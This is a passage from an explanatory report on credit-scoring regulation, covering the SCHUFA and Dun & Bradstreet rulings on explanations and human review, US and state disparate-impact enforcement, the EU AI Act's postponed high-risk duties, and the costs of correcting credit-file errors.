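The federal changes matter most for credit cards, car loans and personal loans, including Apple's and Upstart's products. Borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims over mortgages and other housing loans under the Fair Housing Act, although the federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its regulation on such claims.

States can enforce their own laws against all these lenders. The FTC's *Disparate Impact Policy Statement* expressly leaves state and local law in place. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes. The New York department that investigated the Apple Card has reminded lenders in writing that an unjustified disparate impact may still violate state law. Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its housing law in May 2026.

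The Earnest settlement shows how a state might proceed. Massachusetts alleged that Earnest's use of the cohort default rate violated the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an argument that would now be harder to win. But it also alleged that this use was an unfair practice under the state's consumer protection law, which the CFPB's rule doesn't change.

New Jersey went further in December 2025 with a detailed regulation on disparate impact that covers home lending and automated decisions. The Mortgage Bankers Association, a trade group, sued to block it on 3 September 2026 (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association says the rule lets a challenger rely on national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and does not require the challenger to show that the gap is large or statistically significant.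 In home lending, the lender would have to prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists, a burden that would fall on the company in a dispute like the one at Upstart.

The association argues that a lender's safest response to the rule would be to make race-conscious decisions, which federal law forbids. It also claims that the rule violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The first objection is somewhat persuasive if the association describes the rule accurately. A lender that could face a claim over a gap of one percentage point, perhaps measured on people who never applied to it, might adjust its approvals just to close the gap. The objection is much less persuasive against the procedure Relman Colfax used, which starts from the lender's own applicants, ignores small gaps and rejects alternatives that perform meaningfully worse.

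## The SCHUFA rulings: the right to an explanation and to human review

The American disputes over Upstart and Earnest were about whether a lender's model treats groups fairly. Someone who has just been refused a loan usually wants to know why, and whether anyone will review the decision. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people some right to an answer, and two recent rulings by the EU's highest court have made that right much stronger.

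### A refused loan and a secret score

In July 2018 a woman in Germany applied to TeamBank for a €5,000 loan. She had no record of missed payments and had kept up with a mortgage. The credit agency SCHUFA, which holds data on about 68 million people, sent the bank a score of 85.96%. TeamBank treated this as a "significantly increased to high risk" and turned her down, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

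SCHUFA's percentages estimated the chance that a person would pay, so hers implied about a one-in-seven chance of default. The score came from a formula built for this one loan product, whose customers default more often than ordinary bank customers. That may explain why scores for the product were generally low, but not why hers was.

She asked SCHUFA for the details and asked it to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms. It called the factors and their weights a trade secret and said that its clients, not SCHUFA, decided whom to lend to. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the central legal question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

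### When a score is itself a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU rejected SCHUFA's argument that it had made no decision. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. The effect on the applicant was significant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

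The CJEU also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, which had calculated the score. She could demand one from the bank, but the bank generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it.

The ruling has large consequences for a credit agency because Article 22 bans automated decisions of this kind unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by national or EU law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to give their own view, contest the result and get a human to intervene. It is unclear what human review by a credit agency can achieve. A SCHUFA employee can correct a score but can't grant a loan, and the bank employee who can grant it may not know what is wrong with the score.

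The holding also depends on a factual finding about how much banks rely on the score (Verfassungsblog, 2023). TeamBank told the commissioner that the score was one of many considerations, alongside income and existing debts. If that is enough to fall outside Article 22, a lender could avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever outcome the score indicates.

German courts have disagreed about this. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes a ruling by the regional court in Bamberg, which found that the score clearly determined the outcome even though it need not be the only reason. At a hearing in June 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice took the preliminary view, according to ad-hoc-news, that calculating a score does not necessarily amount to an automated decision, and that the full right to information applies only where there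 is one. The court scheduled its ruling for 21 October 2026. If it keeps to that view, applicants may first have to prove how heavily a bank relied on the score, and the evidence for that is in the bank's files.

### What an explanation has to contain

The second case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a phone contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. When she asked why, the agency gave her information that showed very good credit standing and said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was not enough, but the authority responsible for enforcing the judgment accepted it anyway.

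An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the customer should get the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have to give her a list of scores calculated by the same rule during the year surrounding her own score.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step satisfies the duty. But the agency can't refuse to explain because its model is complex. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result.

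For example, suppose a lender approves anyone with at least 600 points, and an applicant has 570.

| Criterion | On file | Points | What would change them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | None | 400 | Nothing to gain |
| Time at current address | 4 months | 40 | 90 points if the file showed the true figure, 6 years |
| Credit enquiries in the past year | 5 | 70 | 100 points with only one enquiry |
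| Age of oldest credit card | 1 year | 60 | 110 points in ten years' time |

The applicant learns that the address record is wrong and that correcting it would raise the score to 620, enough for the loan. If the record had been right, the applicant could have raised the score to 600 by waiting a few months before applying elsewhere. The age of the credit card is an equally true reason for the refusal, but knowing it does little to help someone who needs money this year.

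The CJEU held that a company can't refuse an explanation simply by citing trade secrets. It must show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's and decides how much to disclose. The CJEU also held that EU law does not allow Austria's rule, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Wisconsin court in the COMPAS sentencing case, by contrast, let the formula stay secret.

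The Wiesbaden court applied both rulings in late 2025. According to PPC Land, it found that SCHUFA must list the factors behind the woman's score in order of influence, say whether data about her neighbourhood played a part, explain how changes in her data would alter the score, and explain why 85.96% counted as high risk. SCHUFA may keep its formula, its exact weights and the make-up of its comparison groups secret. The court told the commissioner to act against SCHUFA but let him choose how. More than seven years had passed since the bank refused the loan, so an explanation would have come too late to help her get it.

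### SCHUFA's new score

In March 2026 SCHUFA launched a score that people can calculate for themselves. It runs from 100 to 999 and adds up points for twelve criteria, while the old scores used roughly 250 pieces of data. SCHUFA says that consumers and companies see the same number for the first time. It previously calculated separate scores for six industries.

The court rulings probably encouraged this, but they may not have caused it. Blasek (2025) notes that SCHUFA dates its transparency campaign to 2022, before either judgment. Lenders have been slow to switch. Only a few were using the new score when SCHUFA postponed the launch in 2025, according to BIIA, and the old one may remain in use until the end of 2028. In the meantime, a person may look up one score while the bank consults another.

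A points table is simple enough for its formula to serve as the explanation, which largely removes the conflict between a full explanation and an intelligible one. The American bail score PSA has the same advantage. Dropping most of the data could make the forecasts worse, though in Florida a model with two variables predicted rearrest as well as COMPAS did with its long questionnaire. Any loss of accuracy would mean more defaults for lenders and more refusals for safe borrowers who look risky on the remaining twelve criteria.

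Openness has also made people angrier about the criteria. The German consumer federation (vzbv) collected complaints from its advice centres between March and May 2026 for *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026). A man with more than €300,000 in readily available money and no debts had a score of 695 and felt wronged. A 22-year-old objected that the score treated normal features of youth, such as a short history at one address, as signs of risk. Others had lost points for changing their bank or electricity supplier to save money. The cases were hand-picked, and vzbv says they can't show how common such problems are.

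A criterion that people complain is illogical may still predict well. People who have recently moved may well default more often, even if most of them pay reliably. But the complaints also point to a harm that accuracy tests don't measure. Some people felt forced to stay with an expensive supplier to protect their score, so the score harmed them even if no lender ever refused them.

A new German law on scoring took effect on 20 November 2026, as part of a wider reform of consumer credit described by the Hamburg research institute iff (2026). The Wiesbaden court had doubted that the old law was a valid basis for SCHUFA's work, because it regulated how companies use scores but not how agencies produce them. vzbv expects the new law to strengthen transparency and restrict unsuitable data, but asks whether it covers every score that outside agencies supply. The digital industry association Bitkom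 (2026) complained that the draft banned address data without exception and did not give companies legal certainty.

### The AI Act: bans in force, duties postponed

The EU's AI Act adds rules for particular uses of AI in lending and criminal justice. One of the two bans relevant here covers social scoring, which means rating people over time on their behaviour or personal characteristics and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they did. An ordinary credit score built from payment records is not social scoring. A phone company that refused customers because of who their friends were would be much closer to it.

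The other ban covers predictions that a person will commit a crime when they are based solely on profiling or on an assessment of the person's personality. It does not apply to systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts directly linked to a crime. A European copy of the Chicago police list would probably fall under the ban if police used it to predict who would commit violence, since a person could be on it without being suspected of any particular crime. VioGén is easier to defend because the process starts with a woman's report of a specific attack, which an officer investigates.

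The Act treats credit scoring and many permitted police and court systems as "high-risk". Developers of these systems must manage risks, check data quality, keep technical records, test accuracy and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Organisations that use the systems must assign competent staff to oversee them. Banks must also assess how a consumer scoring system would affect fundamental rights before they start using it.

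None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the EU's official journal nine days earlier, postponed them. The delay gives standards bodies time to finish the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
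| Bans on social scoring and on predicting crime solely from profiling or personality | In force since 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for high-risk credit, police and court systems | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for systems already in use by then | Only if the design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case |
| Right to an explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system (Article 86) | Not postponed, but its practical effect is doubtful |

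The provision in the third row could matter more than the delay. A bank that has a scoring model in place before December 2027 and never changes it significantly may never have to meet the high-risk duties for it. This gives lenders a reason to keep old models even when fairer ones could replace them.

Article 86 would fill the gap that the SCHUFA case left. It gives people a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that this right holds even when a human was involved, so a lender could not avoid it by having an employee approve the score. The amended Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, applies from 2 August 2026 except where it sets another date, and it sets none for Article 86. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and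 the rules that define "high-risk" are among those postponed. A court may have to decide whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

It is also unclear whether a simple points table counts as AI under the Act. If it does not, SCHUFA's new score and several of the older court tools would be exempt from these duties. For now, someone refused credit in Germany must rely mainly on the GDPR and the new national law.

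### American reasons and Colorado's human review

American lenders have had to explain refusals for decades. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender refuses credit, it must either state the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It can't just cite its internal policy or say that the applicant's score was too low. The duty is the same whether a person or a machine made the decision. The 2026 changes to the American discrimination rules left this duty in place.

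A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, covers refusals based on a credit report. The lender must name the agency that supplied the report and disclose any credit score it used, along with the main factors that lowered it. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute errors, which the agency normally has to investigate within 30 days. In Germany, vzbv is still asking for some of these protections. It wants companies to be required to tell people about the score, who calculated it and what role it played.

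An American in the Wiesbaden woman's position would therefore have received some reasons within weeks, without suing, though she might not have learned much from them. On the government's sample form, a lender can tick phrases such as "length of residence" or "limited credit experience" without indicating how much longer a residence or credit record would have been enough. The European explanation can be more useful, but applicants have to ask for it and may have to take legal action to get it. US federal law gives refused applicants no general right to have a person reconsider the decision.

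Colorado has moved in that direction. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reported on 2 December that the state's Department of Law had adopted rules that expressly count loan servicing and debt collection as consumer financial or lending services. The federal duty to give reasons mostly doesn't cover how a lender treats a borrower who has already defaulted. An automated decision at that stage, such as whether to offer a payment plan, can matter more to the borrower than the original approval.

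The same rules set out when a company may decline a consumer's request for human review. How much the right helps consumers will depend largely on how broad those exceptions are. If a company can decline whenever it considers its model accurate, people the model has scored wrongly will get no review, but a company that can almost never decline will have to review many cases in which nobody disputes the facts.

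### Errors, corrections and who asks for them

Explanations help most when a refusal rests on a mistake, and mistakes in credit files are common. In a 2013 study for Congress, the Federal Trade Commission had about 1,000 American consumers review their reports from the three national credit agencies with a researcher's help. About 26% found at least one potentially important error. After filing disputes, 21% of all participants got a correction, 13% saw a credit score change, and about 5% moved into a better risk category, which could have meant a cheaper loan.

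So roughly four in five of those who found errors got something changed, which is good evidence that contesting a file can work. But the participants had expert help, which most people who receive a refusal letter lack. The figures are also old and come from the United States, and German files hold different data.

Suppose a lender refuses 30 of every 100 applicants, and five of the 100 have an error serious enough to change their risk category. If three of those five are among the refused, at most one refusal in ten is due to an error and could be reversed after an explanation. Those three applicants could gain a great deal. The other 27 would learn why they were refused, and perhaps what to change, but they would still have no loan.

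People can't correct an error they never see. Fiedler (2026), in *SCHUFA-Score*, reports a survey in which most Germans had never looked up their score and hardly understood how it worked. A strong argument for the American approach of sending explanations unasked is that they arrive with the refusal, when people have a reason to read them.

Even people who find an error may not get it fixed. One man told his advice centre that SCHUFA would correct the age of his address only if he paid for an official certificate of residence. It did not tell him where the wrong data had come from. Another man wrote in early April to ask for information and a correction, and had received no reply by May. The right to an explanation gave these people something to contest, but it did not make contesting it easy or free.

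Knowing the reasons may not change behaviour either. Borrowers in Malawi defaulted no less often after a lesson about their loans. Apple Card's programme of concrete steps for refused applicants looks more promising, but it had no comparison group. A lender could cheaply test whether explanations help by sending a detailed one to a random half of its refused applicants and the standard letter to the rest, then counting how many in each group corrected an error, got credit within a year and repaid it.

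### What human reviewers add

Most of the evidence on human judgment comes from courts and police stations, and it is discouraging. Most bail judges made outcomes worse when they overrode a risk score, and Spanish police usually kept the risk level VioGén suggested. If reviewing a loan refusal means letting one employee decide the same file at their own discretion, as Earnest allegedly did, it may add inconsistency or prejudice without catching many mistakes.

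Human review may work better if reviewers have information that the score lacks. The few bail judges who improved on the score used information that was missing from the data, as Chicago's outreach workers did. A loan reviewer could do the same if the applicant can show that a debt belongs to somebody else, or that a new job has replaced the one on file. The GDPR's right to give one's own view is therefore as important as the right to human intervention, since it is how new facts reach the reviewer.

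In one complaint to vzbv, a man who disagreed with his score had asked SCHUFA to check it, and SCHUFA replied that the score was correct and could not be changed. The calculation may have been correct, but repeating it with the same data and formula can only confirm the first result, unless somebody also checks whether the data are right.

Refused applicants may deserve a second look. The marginal applicants whom the South African lender approved at random repaid nearly as often as ordinary new customers, so a reviewer who concentrated on people just below the threshold might find many who would repay. But that trial doesn't show that a reviewer could tell which applicants would repay.

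### Gaming and cost

Credit agencies object that once people know the criteria, they can raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay. Someone might, for example, open a credit card they never use just to improve their score. As more people do this, the criterion predicts less, and honest borrowers who don't do it look worse by comparison. The objection is strongest for details that are easy to change and only loosely connected to repayment.

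The argument that disclosure lets people game their scores is much weaker for the facts that usually matter most. A person who raises a score by paying bills on time has done what the lender wanted, and nobody can acquire a fifteen-year account history in a month. An explanation to one applicant also reveals far less than a published formula. SCHUFA has weakened its own argument by publishing its new points table. The Wiesbaden judges saw no plausible reason to keep the details of the woman's score from her after SCHUFA had announced that it would publish the table.

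The German complaints suggest that the bigger problem may be honest people changing harmless behaviour to protect their scores. A household that stays with an expensive electricity supplier for this reason loses money, and the lender gains nothing. SCHUFA says it is working on how it treats contract changes. Dropping the criterion would help if the score predicts nearly as well without it. Hiding it again would not help, because people would still lose points without knowing why.

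The other objection is cost. SCHUFA handles about 320,000 enquiries a day. If 1% of them led to a request for review and each review took 20 minutes, they would take about 130 full-time staff. An hour of staff time could use up much of the profit on a phone contract worth €120 a year. Companies might respond by raising prices or refusing customers who seem likely to cause problems.

Explanations need not cost much, since a computer that adds up twelve numbers can also print them. Human review costs money, but a company can limit the expense by having software handle simple corrections and staff review only disputed facts and the cases of people close to the threshold. Consumers now pay some of the cost of checking, as did the man who had to buy a certificate to prove how long he had lived at his address.
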